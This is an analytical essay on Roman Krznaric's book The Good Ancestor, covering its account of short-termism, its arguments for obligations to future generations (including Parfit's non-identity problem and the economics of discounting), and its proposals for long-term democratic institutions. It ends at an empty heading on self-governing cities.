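# Roman Krznaric's The Good Ancestor: argument, structure and reception

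## The book and its diagnosis of short-termism

Roman Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor* (2020) is a work of popular philosophy about how far ahead people and governments should look. Krznaric argues that the living, especially in rich countries, use the future as a dumping ground for damage they would rather not deal with now. This habit, called short-termism, gives near-term results so much weight that later harm is ignored. His remedy is long-term thinking, which he defines as planning and caring at least a hundred years ahead. That is roughly the length of a long human life, so anyone who thinks further ahead is thinking about a world they will not see.

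Krznaric grew up in Sydney and Hong Kong, earned a doctorate at the University of Essex and spent about a decade researching and teaching democratic governance before leaving academia to write for the general public. His earlier books include *Empathy*, and he founded the Empathy Museum, an arts organisation. He is a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes thinking on a scale of 10,000 years. His wife is the economist Kate Raworth, whose "doughnut" model he adopts in the economic proposals of *The Good Ancestor*.

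WH Allen published the book in Britain in July 2020 with the subtitle *How to Think Long Term in a Short-Term World*. The Experiment published the American edition that November with the subtitle *A Radical Prescription for Long-Term Thinking*, and both publishers issued paperbacks in 2021. The reviewer for the RIBA Journal, a magazine for architects, pointed out that Krznaric wrote the book before the COVID-19 pandemic.

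### Salk's question and the colonised future

The title comes from Jonas Salk, who led the team behind the first successful polio vaccine. According to Huw Morris, who interviewed Krznaric, Salk asked in 1977, "Are we being good ancestors?" *How Can We Be Good Ancestors?* (2020), an announcement from the book's American publisher, The Experiment, presents Salk's refusal to patent the vaccine as the model of generosity to later generations. Krznaric is more interested in what Salk came to believe afterwards.

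Krznaric explained Salk's thinking to Caspar Henderson in *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*. Salk thought that almost everything in nature and society grows along an S-shaped curve, in which growth accelerates, reaches a turning point, slows, and may then decline. He believed civilisation had been accelerating for thousands of years and was now nearing the turning point. Individualism and quick growth had suited the period of acceleration but would do harm on the upper part of the curve, where people would need collective values and longer foresight. Salk's question was therefore about a particular moment in history, and Krznaric turns it into a practical one by asking *how* people can be good ancestors.

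Krznaric also told Henderson that in all his years of studying democracy, it had never occurred to him that future generations are disenfranchised, as slaves and women once were. From this he drew the book's central claim, that humankind has colonised the future. "We treat the future like a distant colonial outpost devoid of people," he writes, a place to leave ecological damage, technological risk and nuclear waste. He compares this to *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", the legal doctrine Britain used to take Australia as though no one lived there. He says people today treat the future as *tempus nullius*, or nobody's time.

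The image conveys that people not yet born will be harmed by what others do and have no power to stop it. They have no vote or representative, and they cannot influence a market by refusing to buy. They also cannot protest; as Krznaric observes in his TED talk *How to be a good ancestor* (Amara transcript), they cannot leap in front of the king's horse like a suffragette or join Gandhi's Salt March.

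Krznaric's colonial metaphor is hard to fault as a description of future people's powerlessness, but the comparison with Australia is weaker. *Terra nullius* was false when Britain relied on it, because people were living on the land, whereas *tempus nullius* is literally true for now, because nobody lives in 2150 yet. The analogy holds only if people who do not exist can already have claims on people who do. Krznaric defends that premise separately, as a matter of intergenerational justice, and a reader who rejects it will see the colonial language as mere rhetoric. He also stresses that each generation hands down cities, medicines and knowledge along with its waste, so the accusation has to concern burdens that later people cannot pay to remove. In *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, he gave Luke Robert Mason the example of the melting Greenland ice sheet, which no amount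 of money will allow our descendants to reverse.

### How the book is laid out

The book has three parts, twelve chapters and an appendix. In Part One, "The Tug of War for Time", Krznaric poses Salk's question and argues that the human brain is capable of the long-term thinking it requires. Part Two, "Six Ways to Think Long", gives a chapter to each of six habits of mind, which he offers as a toolkit for individuals and the culture. Part Three, "Bring On the Time Rebellion", covers institutions, with chapters on democracy, the economy and culture, and a final chapter on the path of the good ancestor. In it he praises "time rebels", his name for people and groups who work against short-termism on behalf of future generations. The appendix sets out the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which he uses to score and compare how well countries serve those generations.

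This order reflects a theory of history. According to the RIBA Journal, Krznaric agrees with H. G. Wells that human history is in essence a history of ideas, and thinks the survival of civilisation depends substantially on a battle between short and long views. Readers who believe that interests and power mainly drive politics will want the argument to rely far more on Part Three than on Part Two.

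### The marshmallow brain and the acorn brain

Krznaric's second chapter answers the objection that human beings are not made to care about the next century. He condensed it in an essay, the Long Now Foundation's *How Humans Grew Acorn Brains*. He calls the pull of instant reward the "marshmallow brain" and traces it to neural equipment about 80 million years old that humans share with rats. The "acorn brain" is the capacity for long-range planning, which he locates in the frontal lobe, especially the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and dates to the last two million years.

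Krznaric's first piece of evidence for the marshmallow brain is the experiment it is named after. In the 1960s, Stanford psychologists put a marshmallow in front of a child and promised a second one if the child could leave it alone for 15 minutes, which most could not do. Krznaric also cites social media, whose designers, he says, exploit the same circuits to keep people clicking and swiping.

He concedes that the experiment has well-known critics. Children from wealthier homes find it easier to wait, while a child who distrusts the adult or fears scarcity has good reason to eat at once. This concession weakens his case more than he acknowledges. If waiting depends heavily on whether a child expects the promise to be kept, the test partly measures circumstances, and grabbing the marshmallow may be sound judgement rather than an ancient impulse. Later replications have mostly challenged a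 different claim, that a child's waiting time predicts success in adult life. Krznaric's argument does not depend on that claim. It requires only that immediate rewards tempt people, which hardly anyone disputes, though the experiment does little to establish it.

For the acorn brain he leans on comparison with other animals and on evolutionary history. A chimpanzee will strip a branch to make a tool for poking into a termite hole, but it will never make a dozen and put them aside for next week. People save for pensions and draw up song lists for their own funerals. Krznaric then gathers four explanations of how the ability arose:

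- Hunters and foragers who found their way across country had to map time as well as place, working out how long it would take to reach the forest and get home.
- Grandmothers who lived past childbearing age helped children survive, and so tied people into families spanning about five generations, two back and two forward from their own.
- Cooperation rewarded those who could foresee that a favour given today would come back later.
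- Toolmakers who shaped stone on several planes had to hold a sequence of future steps in mind.

Other scholarship supports the general claim. Adam Bulley, in *The History and Future of Human Prospection*, treats mental time travel into the future as the kind of prediction most closely connected to adaptive human functioning. But a hunting trip lasts hours or days, a stone tool takes less time to make, and even the grandmother effect reaches only two generations ahead, all short of Krznaric's hundred-year minimum. A line from *The Good Ancestor* that Derek Sivers copied into his notes on the book also suggests a shorter horizon: for most people "the future goes dark after 15 to 20 years."

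The evidence suggests that people are good at planning within a lifetime or a little beyond it. The Great Wall of China and the medieval cathedrals, which Krznaric also credits to the acorn brain, needed dynasties and churches to continue the work after the planners died. Krznaric partly accepts this. He told Mason that the short-term brain is more dominant than the acorn brain, and that brains are not the whole explanation because culture has pushed people further towards the here and now.

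### Six drivers of short-termism

The book's six drivers describe that cultural push. Krznaric pictures them as one team in a tug of war against his six ways of thinking. Logan's *Book review* (2022), in the *Journal of Tourism Futures*, pairs each driver with one of the ways of thinking. Krznaric's digest of the book, the Long Now Foundation's *Six Ways to Think Long Term*, contains the same twelve items.

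| Driver of short-termism | Way of thinking opposed to it | Its aim |
|---|---|---|
| Tyranny of the clock | Deep-time humility | See human history as an eyeblink in cosmic time |
| Digital distraction | Legacy mindset | Be remembered well by posterity |
| Political presentism | Intergenerational justice | Consider the seventh generation ahead |
| Speculative capitalism | Cathedral thinking | Plan projects beyond a human lifetime |
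| Networked uncertainty | Holistic forecasting | Envision several pathways for civilisation |
| Perpetual progress | Transcendent goal | Strive for one-planet thriving |

The earliest cause Krznaric describes is the clock. Mechanical clocks in the fourteenth century chimed perhaps once an hour or every quarter hour. By 1700 most had minute hands, and by 1800 second hands were standard. Merchants and then factory owners used clocks to divide the working day, and people came to see time less as the cycles of moon and season and more as a line divided into ever smaller units. Digital distraction affects attention in a similar way. His favourite example is the Buy Now button. He imagines replacing it with buttons that read "Buy in a Week" or "Buy in a Year" and send the shopper a reminder when the time is up.

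Elections and markets encourage short-termism through incentives. A politician who faces voters every few years has reason to prefer policies that bring results before the next election, and companies with near-term interests press for the same. Krznaric described this to Henderson as a failure of feedback, because future people cannot reward or punish anyone in office. Speculative capitalism rewards people who trade on quick rises and falls in price, a pattern he traces from the Dutch tulip bubble of 1637 to the crash of 2008.

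Networked uncertainty is an odder item on the list. Krznaric argues that risks are now linked across the world, so a shock in one place spreads fast and even the near future becomes hard to predict. But a planner who shortens her plans because she cannot see far ahead is responding sensibly to ignorance, and urging her to care more about future generations will not help. She needs better methods, so the pairing with forecasting makes good sense.

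Perpetual progress, the pursuit of endless growth in economic output, fits the heading least well, because someone who expects two more centuries of growth has a long horizon by ordinary standards. Krznaric compares such people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, to a child who thinks a balloon can keep expanding without bursting. He acknowledges what growth has achieved, and told Mason that without scientific advance his partner would very likely have died in childbirth. But he objects that believers in growth ignore its collateral damage, such as carbon emissions and the loss of species. This is short-termism in that it disregards later harm, though it has little to do with a short attention span.

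Other pairings are looser. It is not obvious why wanting to be remembered well should counter digital distraction in particular, and intergenerational justice could be an answer to speculative capitalism as easily as to short-term politics. Krznaric's argument does not depend on exact matches, since he holds that none of the six ways is enough alone.

### Whether short-termism is growing

Krznaric told Mason that time "has been speeding up for half a millennium", and his main evidence is the history of clocks. That history shows that people measure time more finely than they used to, but not that the average person planned further ahead in 1600 than today. Several of his own examples are evidence against a steady decline in long-term thinking. Tulip speculation is almost four centuries old, and he cites Jared Diamond's argument that short-term decisions have been at the root of collapsing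 civilisations for centuries, which would make short-termism an old problem. Some planning horizons have also lengthened. North Vancouver extended its city plan from 30 years to 100 in 2007, and many governments now run offices to scan for distant risks.

To show that short-termism has grown, Krznaric would have to track the same kind of decision over time, such as how long investors hold shares or how far ahead ministries budget. He lists accelerating devices instead, so the growth remains largely an assumption.

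Krznaric made a better argument in the same conversation. He said that modern institutions date from an age when the Earth could more or less absorb the harm people did to it, and that it no longer can. If that is right, short-termism need not have grown, because the same impatience does far more damage when people have fossil fuels and nuclear weapons.

### The dangers, and the small place of artificial intelligence

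Krznaric warns of dangers including ecological collapse, nuclear war, genetically engineered pandemics and threats from artificial intelligence. On page 5 he defines existential risks as "low-probability but high-impact events which could be caused by new technologies". Specialists usually reserve the term for human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Krznaric's definition doesn't require harm that severe. Read strictly, it also excludes ecological collapse caused by long-established industries, the danger he writes about most.

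Krznaric cites the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), this includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. People often repeat the number as the chance of human extinction alone, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* does. One in six is also high for a risk described as "low-probability", although the phrase may still suit many of the individual risks that make up the total.

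Krznaric writes little about artificial intelligence in the book. None of the twelve chapter titles mentions it, and his summary of the book for the Long Now Foundation mentions it once, in a reference to AI-controlled lethal autonomous weapons. When he spoke to Mason, superintelligence came up only in passing, during a discussion of transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings with technology. There he worried about a split between an enhanced rich minority and everyone else.

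Ord's priorities are very different. He ranks unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals at odds with human ones, as the greatest single risk, and puts nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each. Krznaric uses Ord's total of one in six but not his ranking, so the figure doesn't support the book's emphasis on ecology. AlterNet also reports that Ord thinks disasters that kill billions of people without ending civilisation are probably far more likely than the worst case. This supports the book's emphasis better, because a good ancestor would have reason to prevent those disasters too.

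## Six ways to think long term

Krznaric thinks the response to these dangers has to begin with how people think, and he teaches a different habit in each of the six chapters of Part Two. Dan Jones, who reviewed the book for *BJGP Life* in December 2020, says two of the habits stretch the imagination, two deepen care for future people and two improve planning. The rest of the argument depends on that care, because a person can picture the year 2300 and plan for it well without believing that she owes anything to the people who will live then.

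### Deep time and legacy

Deep-time humility (also misprinted as "Deep-Time Humanity") means measuring one's own era against the age of the planet. Krznaric borrows an image from the writer John McPhee, in which the Earth's history is the old English yard, measured from a king's nose to his fingertips, and filing a single fingernail would erase all of human history. Yet people took only about two centuries to endanger a living world that had developed over billions of years. Krznaric wants this disproportion to make people hesitate before they disrupt something like the carbon cycle. To cultivate this humility, he recommends contemplating very old things, such as bristlecone pines that have lived for almost 5,000 years.

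He admits that this works only weakly. He told Darmody, in *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, that tables of geological periods have "never done anything for me really", and he told Mason that two centuries of art about deep time have had less influence than the factory clock and the iPhone. The reasoning also has a gap, because the thought that humans are tiny can console as easily as it alarms. If our whole history is so brief, one more careless century hardly matters. The exercise moves only readers who already think life on Earth is worth protecting.

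The legacy mindset starts from the common wish to be remembered well. An oligarch who wants his name on an art gallery wing is seeking an egoistic legacy, and parents who hope to hand down a house or a language are seeking a familial one. A good ancestor tries to earn the gratitude of strangers. One of Krznaric's models is Wangari Maathai, who founded the Green Belt Movement in Kenya. According to the Long Now Foundation, the movement had trained more than 25,000 women in forestry and planted 40 million trees by the time she died in 2011.

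Krznaric suggests stirring this motive with a "death nudge", a reminder of one's own mortality. TIME's *Why Thinking About Your Death May Prompt You to Save the Planet* describes a study in *Psychological Science* which found that such reminders can strengthen people's desire to do lasting good for later generations. The reminder can be as slight as reading about a death in a newspaper or walking past a funeral hall. The book also has a longer exercise, which the RIBA Journal found memorable. Each reader imagines a young person they know, now aged 90, giving a speech about the reader's legacy, and then writes the speech.

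A brief reminder of death, such as walking past a funeral hall, is a weak basis for policy, because a government has to keep paying for a flood barrier long after the reminder. The reminder also doesn't favour one kind of legacy over another, and may simply lead the oligarch to seek his legacy through an art gallery again. Krznaric accepts that how we want to be remembered is a separate question from what we owe, and he covers what we owe in its own chapter.

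### Four arguments for a duty to future people

That chapter responds to a quip often credited to Groucho Marx: why should I care about future generations when they have never done anything for me? Krznaric gives four arguments in reply, which Völkerrechtsblog's *Intergenerational Justice* (2022) summarises. His *Future generations deserve good ancestors. Will you be one?* (2020) sets out three of them at greater length.

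Krznaric takes the Arrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a person there. If the archer should have known that somebody might be in the wood, he is guilty of gross negligence, and it is no excuse that the victim was far away or that he cannot identify them. Parfit holds that distance in time is no excuse either. Krznaric adds that planting a bomb on a train is as wrong with a ten-year timer as with a ten-minute one, and he compares nuclear waste to an arrow that stays in flight for millennia.

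The Arrow is a strong reply to the excuse it targets. But it covers only harm, so it cannot establish that the living owe their descendants benefits such as savings or cathedrals. It also leaves open how much risk is reasonable. Krznaric writes, "The fewer arrows we fire, the better," but this gives little guidance when the power station that produces the waste also heats people's homes.

For the Scale, Krznaric puts everyone alive on one side of a balance and everyone yet to be born on the other. He uses a calculation by the writer Richard Fisher, which compares 6.75 trillion births over the next 50,000 years with 7.7 billion living people, a ratio of 877 to one. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a constant 135 million births a year. In Triodos Bank's *Q&A with Roman Krznaric*, he states the assumption as birth rates that "level off and stabilise". If people live for about 75 years,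 this implies a constant population of roughly ten billion for 50,000 years.

Small departures from the assumption change the answer greatly. If births fell by half a per cent a year from the same starting point, only about 27 billion more people would ever be born, three and a half times the number now alive. Krznaric's essay also assumes there will be no mass extinction, although the book cites Ord's one-in-six risk of catastrophe in the coming century. If that risk persisted, which Ord does not predict, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries, long enough for fewer than 70 billion births. The ratio also depends on the period Krznaric chose. It is about 18 to one over 1,000 years and nearly 9,000 to one over 500,000 years, although choosing a different period does not change anyone's duties.

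The number of future people does not by itself create a duty to them. It adds weight only if each person has a claim on us to begin with, and only people affected by present decisions should be counted. Krznaric draws the modest conclusion that we cannot ignore the wellbeing of so many. But a reader who treated 877 to one as a weight could justify almost any sacrifice by the living. Krznaric raises this worry himself, pointing to 150 million children at risk of dying from malnutrition. He answers that present and future claims overlap, because today's children are part of the future generations and cuts in fossil fuels help both. That is true of many policies, but it doesn't help a minister who can fund either food aid this year or sea walls for the next century.

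The Blindfold adapts John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* credits Rawls with the first systematic account, within a theory of justice, of obligations to future people. He asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, sex or talents. Krznaric hides their generation as well. Someone who fears being born into the worst-off generation will choose rules that protect it, whenever it lives. Unlike the Scale, this argument therefore protects today's poor as well as the people of 2220. It is difficult to decide who stands behind the veil, because policies affect how many people will ever live, and which ones, so nobody can settle the group's membership before it chooses.

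The Baton applies the golden rule across generations: "do unto future generations as you would have past generations do unto you." Krznaric asks readers what they wish their forebears had never left them, and suggests colonial racism and an industrial system run on hydrocarbons. He also tells the Talmud's story of a man who plants a carob tree that will not fruit in his lifetime, because his ancestors planted for him. The rule is appealing but hard to apply to a mixed inheritance, since the industrial history Krznaric regrets also helped produce the medicine he is grateful for.

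### The non-identity problem

Parfit, whose arrow example Krznaric uses, also developed the most serious objection to that use. *Energy Policy and the Further Future* compares two catastrophes. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. The same people would have lived whether or not he checked, so his laziness made things worse for them. In the second, a community chooses a risky energy policy that raises living standards slightly for two centuries and then causes a similar disaster.

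The second choice also changes who is born. Each of us came from a particular conception, and a policy that changes people's work and evenings changes when they conceive. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so shifted the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the victims' lives are still worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them, because they would never have lived without it.

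The Arrow fits the technician's case exactly but the energy policy badly, and burning fossil fuels, one of Krznaric's main examples, is an energy policy. The Baton has a more serious problem. It leads readers to wish that their ancestors had not industrialised as they did, but Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways. The Scale avoids the problem if it measures total wellbeing regardless of whose it is, but that raises the question of whether we have a duty to bring those trillions of people into existence.

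Parfit rejects the comparison between a community choosing a policy and a drunk driver who is still to blame for the loss of a man's leg, even if the injury later keeps the man out of a war that would have killed him. The driver could not have known about the war, whereas a community that understands the problem knows beforehand that its policy will be worse for nobody.

Parfit does not conclude that the risky policy is acceptable. "I deny that wrongs require victims," he writes. He tests the idea on two medical programmes. One would treat women during pregnancy, so that 1,000 children a year were born without a certain handicap. The other would advise women to delay conception, so that 1,000 different children were born without it. He is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile, which suggests that the identity of the children does not matter. In *Future people, the non-identity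 problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), Parfit later proposed principles that count existence as a possible benefit to the person who exists.

Krznaric quotes the Arrow in his essay without mentioning the problem, and he doesn't answer it in his long interview with Mason. He could adopt Parfit's answer, but he would then have to say that a ruined planet is worse than a healthy one whoever lives there. That would weaken the colonial metaphor, because Britain took Australia from people who would have been there anyway. The problem is smaller over short periods, because many of the people whom today's emissions will harm are already alive, and the Arrow applies to them as it stands.

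### Discounting

A duty to later people still leaves open how much to spend on them. Governments often decide with discounting, which turns a benefit B that arrives in t years into a present value:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

The discount rate r works like compound interest in reverse. These are the present values of a benefit of 1,000 at three constant rates:

| Discount rate | Benefit arrives in 50 years | Benefit arrives in 100 years |
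|---|---|---|
| 1% | 608 | 370 |
| 3.5% | 179 | 32 |
| 10% | 9 | less than 1 |

Krznaric says that benefits more than about 50 years away become negligible. This is true at a discount rate of 10%, which Parfit (1981) uses as an illustration in *An attack on the social discount rate*. At 3.5%, a benefit keeps almost a fifth of its value after 50 years, though little remains after 100.

Krznaric objects to the whole practice of discounting, which he calls "a weapon of intergenerational oppression disguised as a rational economic methodology". He holds that people have equal worth whenever they are born, so he sees no justification for giving their interests less weight the later they live. He cites Frank Ramsey, whom he describes as the inventor of discounting. In 1928 Ramsey called discounting the welfare of later generations "ethically indefensible".

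Ramsey's complaint was narrower than Krznaric's. The formula that economists draw from his work has two parts:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the weight that wellbeing loses merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The product ηg reflects the common view that a pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If our descendants will be much richer than we are, saving a pound for them transfers it from poorer people to richer ones. Ramsey condemned only δ, and an argument from the equal worth of present and future people also counts only against δ.

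If δ is 0.5%, η is 1.5 and g is 2%, the discount rate is 3.5%, and 1,000 due in a hundred years is worth about 32 today. Removing δ raises that value to about 52, while removing ηg raises it to about 607. On these figures, most of the shrinkage that angers Krznaric comes from ηg, which his principle does not apply to.

Krznaric's example of the Greenland ice sheet is a valid objection to the ηg term. Wealth cannot compensate later people for a loss that money cannot repair, so planners should not discount that loss as though it were financial. He could also argue for a lower discount rate because he doubts that growth can continue. If consumption falls, g becomes negative and ηg lowers the rate, possibly below zero. He may therefore disagree with economists' forecasts more than with their formula.

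Most moral philosophers agree with Krznaric about δ. Mogensen acknowledges this in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, but suggests that philosophers have neglected reasons that depend on our relationships to particular people. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate on grounds of risk. If the only risk were Ord's one in six per century, the rate would be about 0.18% a year, and the 1,000 would still count for 833.

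Parfit replies that planners should then discount for risk rather than for time, which can lead them to the wrong conclusions. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?* takes a middle position, that the rate stands in for real moral considerations but approximates them poorly in climate policy. This criticism is easier to defend than Krznaric's charge of oppression, and it would still support much of what he wants from governments.

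### Cathedrals and sewers

Cathedral thinking means starting projects whose benefits will outlast the people who start them. Ulm Minster in Germany took more than 500 years to complete, but Krznaric's most useful example is London's sewer system, which the city still uses. Parliament rushed through emergency legislation during the Great Stink of 1858, when raw sewage fouled the Thames, and the engineer Joseph Bazalgette built the sewers. Krznaric told Mason that the planners were looking at least a hundred years ahead. He wants today's governments to plan as far ahead and accept a large cost now for something their citizens' great-grandchildren will use.

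The London sewers are an awkward model for concern about the unborn because they were a lasting solution to a problem people already had. The politicians who funded them could smell the river, and Bazalgette lived to see the sewers working. Krznaric partly concedes this in a sentence that the RIBA Journal highlights, which says that long-term planning has "frequently emerged from moments of crisis", especially when the crisis affected people in power. Climate change will reach many powerful people late or not at all. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which stores over a million seeds in Arctic rock and is planned to last a thousand years, fits his idea better because its builders were preparing for losses that might never come.

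A long horizon can also serve bad ends. Krznaric's examples include Hitler's Thousand Year Reich, the ruling family of North Korea and Gus Levy, the former head of Goldman Sachs, who boasted that his bank was "long-term greedy". He concludes that cathedral thinking needs to be guided by intergenerational justice and a worthwhile goal.

### Forecasting and the S-curve

Planning a century ahead requires some idea of what is coming, but according to the passages Sivers copied from the book, professional forecasters did worse on average than simple rules such as "always predict no change". Holistic forecasting therefore replaces single predictions with three broad pathways. In Breakdown, societies carry on as they are until their institutions collapse. In Reform, which Krznaric thinks is more likely, they respond too little and only delay the collapse. In Transformation, they change their values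 and institutions deeply enough to last. A pandemic or a new technology can move a society from one pathway to another, so he advises people seeking change to be ready to use such shocks to bring about Transformation.

None of Krznaric's pathways allows for "green growth" to succeed, because he places it under Reform, which by definition only postpones the end.

The S-curve, which Krznaric took from Salk, underlies these pathways. He told Mason that nothing grows forever, "Neither a forest or your children's feet", and he applies the curve to whole civilisations, including their decline. As evidence he cites the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp, who studied 90 ancient civilisations and found an average lifespan of 336 years.

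An average lifespan cannot show that civilisations follow a curve, because they could end at any age and for any reason and still have that average. An S-curve in the strict sense also levels off at a ceiling, as the growth of children's feet does, rather than ending in a fall. It isn't always clear when a civilisation has ended, either. Writers on the website Resilience give the example of the Byzantine Empire after the seventh century, which lost territory and people but reorganised itself, though they caution that they are not historians.

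Researchers also disagree about what drives collapse. Existential Crunch's *Mapping out collapse research* attributes the idea that cultures resemble organisms to just one of several schools. *Theories and Models* discusses a nearly opposite rule, that the longer a society has survived, the longer its remaining life expectancy, but warns that this cannot predict when any particular society will collapse. In the interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, Kemp emphasises rising inequality, a cause that people could do something about. He argues that elites extract so much that they weaken society until disease, war or climate change can destroy it.

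Some theorists do propose a general cycle. IFLScience's *Human civilization at junction between an evolutionary leap or an authoritarian collapse* reports one, by a researcher named Ahmed, that runs through growth, stability, decline and transformation, but notes that such work still lacks ways to ground its foresight in evidence. Krznaric does not claim that history follows a fixed law. "Nothing in history is inevitable until it happens," he told Mason, and he expects our civilisation to die only if it fails to make fundamental changes. Read that way, the S-curve is a warning about physical limits, and measurements of soils, forests and the atmosphere are better evidence for it than a list of fallen empires.

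### One-planet thriving

The sixth habit is to choose a goal for the human species. Krznaric's goal is "one-planet thriving", which means meeting human needs within the limits of Earth's living systems. He bases it on two rules from ecological economics, a field he associates with Herman Daly: use resources no faster than the Earth can regenerate them, and create waste no faster than it can absorb it. The Global Footprint Network estimates that humanity now uses the equivalent of about 1.6 Earths a year. Krznaric takes the underlying idea from the biologist Janine Benyus, that an animal can't look after its descendants ten thousand generations from now but can take care of the place that will support them.

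This goal competes with others, including settling other planets. Krznaric replies that making Mars habitable could take centuries, if it is possible at all, and that nowhere in the solar system beyond Earth is as hospitable as even the Antarctic or the top of Everest. He compares the choice to mountaineering, where climbers stock base camp before trying the summit, and is happy for people to terraform Mars once they can live within Earth's means. He also objects to transhumanism as a goal because he fears it could create an enhanced elite.

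The base-camp argument is persuasive about what should come first. Krznaric also claims that dreams of escape make people neglect the Earth, but this is a guess about psychology, since someone can want both a settlement on Mars and lower emissions. Daly's rules are incomplete. Copper does not grow back, so a rule about regeneration cannot determine how much each generation may use. That is a question of justice between generations, and none of the four arguments gives a figure.

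Because one-planet thriving is a goal about a place, it largely avoids the non-identity problem. A clean river is better than a poisoned one whichever people end up living beside it. The goal also makes distant forecasts less important, as Krznaric seems to recognise. In Earth4All's *Decolonising future generations through long-term thinking*, he says that long-term thinking does not in practice require projecting 100 or 300 years ahead, provided that people live within the planet's boundaries. This is sensible advice but hard to reconcile with his hundred-year minimum.

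## Proposed reforms and the evidence on democracy

In *Four Ways to Redesign Democracy for Future Generations* (Resilience, 2020), an essay he wrote as the book came out, Krznaric argues that short-termism is built into representative democracy. He doesn't expect better habits of thought to change governments by themselves, and he doubts that electing more far-sighted politicians would be enough. His remedy is "deep democracy", his name for institutions that give future generations a voice. Campaigners, officials and academics have proposed more than 70 such reforms. Krznaric groups the ones he finds most promising under guardians of the future, citizens' assemblies, intergenerational rights and self-governing cities.

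### Guardians of the future

A guardian is an official or public body whose job is to represent children and people not yet born. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, whose 17 members study long-range questions about technology, work and the environment. Krznaric's main example is Wales, the first country to introduce a commissioner for future generations, according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 created the post. Sophie Howe, who held it when Krznaric was writing, examined policies for their effects thirty years ahead.

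The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can advise public bodies, review how they apply the Act and make recommendations. According to the commissioner's website, a review cannot overturn a decision a public body has already made, and the commissioner cannot intervene in planning decisions. Under the Act, a public body may also reject a recommendation if it has good reason. Krznaric describes the post's main power as naming and shaming, and he told Henderson that Howe herself acknowledged its weakness. He favours a UK-wide commissioner with legal power to hold public bodies to account.

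Derek Walker held the Welsh post as of July 2026, according to his office's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). In March 2026 the Welsh Government told the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that the commissioner's reviews had embedded the Act in the processes they examined. In the same answer, *WQ98173* (2026), it credited the commissioner with helping to bring about a 2023 duty on socially responsible procurement. A cross-party Senedd committee backed a formal review of the Act the same year, a move Walker welcomed in *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter of the Future Generations Act*. The government's praise is modest evidence, since the commissioner is supposed to criticise the government, but it suggests that an official without a veto can change how civil servants work.

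Green House Think Tank's *Guardians of the Future* proposes a stronger guardian, a body drawn by lot, like a jury, with a veto over legislation. Krznaric himself asks why adults should speak for angry teenage climate strikers who could speak for themselves, and a veto would make this problem worse. Unborn people cannot tell a guardian that she has misjudged their interests, or remove her. An adviser who guesses wrongly does little damage, but a guardian with a veto could block what a majority of living voters want because of that wrong guess.

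### Citizens' assemblies

Krznaric's second reform is meant to keep guardians in check. Assemblies of randomly chosen people aged 12 and over would hear from experts, deliberate on long-term questions and have a defined power to enforce their conclusions. He suggests that Britain could turn the House of Lords into a "House of the Future" of this kind. If it kept the Lords' present powers, it could delay most bills for about a year before the elected Commons overruled it.

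Existing assemblies are mostly advisory. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 recommended changing the law on abortion, but parliament had to call the referendum and voters made the decision. Including 12-year-olds would also depart from existing practice. Scotland's Climate Assembly instead had a separate assembly for under-16s, which met the adults at key moments, as demnext's *Children and young people's assemblies* describes.

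The argument for assemblies is that their members don't need to win re-election and have time to think. Krznaric cites the political scientist Graham Smith, who found that assemblies are better than traditional institutions at getting participants to consider long-term effects. His favourite example is Japan's Future Design movement. Residents first discuss their town's plans as themselves, then put on yellow ceremonial robes and imagine that they live there in 2060, at their present age. Krznaric reports in *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?* (2020) that people consistently favour more transformative plans as residents of 2060. Organisers originally gave the two roles to separate groups, but this caused tension between the groups.

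People told to speak for the residents of 2060 will naturally argue for those residents' interests, so a bolder plan shows little about what the participants would pay for. Better evidence comes from the town of Yahaba, where a Future Design discussion of decaying water pipes led to an agreement to raise water rates by 6%. This evidence is also limited, because many of the residents who pay the higher rates will live to use the new pipes.

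### Intergenerational rights and ecocide

Constitutional rights would let courts overrule a government that neglects future people, although a legislature with enough votes could amend the constitution. In 1993 the lawyer Antonio Oposa, acting for 43 children, won a case in the Philippines that established future generations' right to a healthy environment. Krznaric also cites the Urgenda case of 2019, in which Dutch courts relied on the European Convention on Human Rights to make the government meet its targets for cutting emissions. That case concerned the duty to protect the country's citizens from future climate change. It suggests that the rights of living people can provide much of the same protection, at least over the next few decades, without anyone having to decide whether the unborn have rights.

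Krznaric doubts that governments that fail to protect people alive today will obey court rulings on behalf of future generations. There is some evidence for this in the first version of the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which Jamie McQuilkin published in 2018. Countries whose constitutions mention future generations scored no better on average than other countries. But these mentions may not create enforceable rights, so the finding is evidence against symbolic clauses more than against court cases.

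Krznaric also wants international law to recognise ecocide, the extensive destruction of the living world, as a crime. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed in September 2024 that the International Criminal Court add ecocide to the crimes it tries, but the court's member states had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025. If they did, the court could prosecute individuals such as ministers and company directors. Member states could still exempt themselves by not ratifying the amendment, and the United States, China, India and Russia do not belong to the court.

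### Self-governing cities

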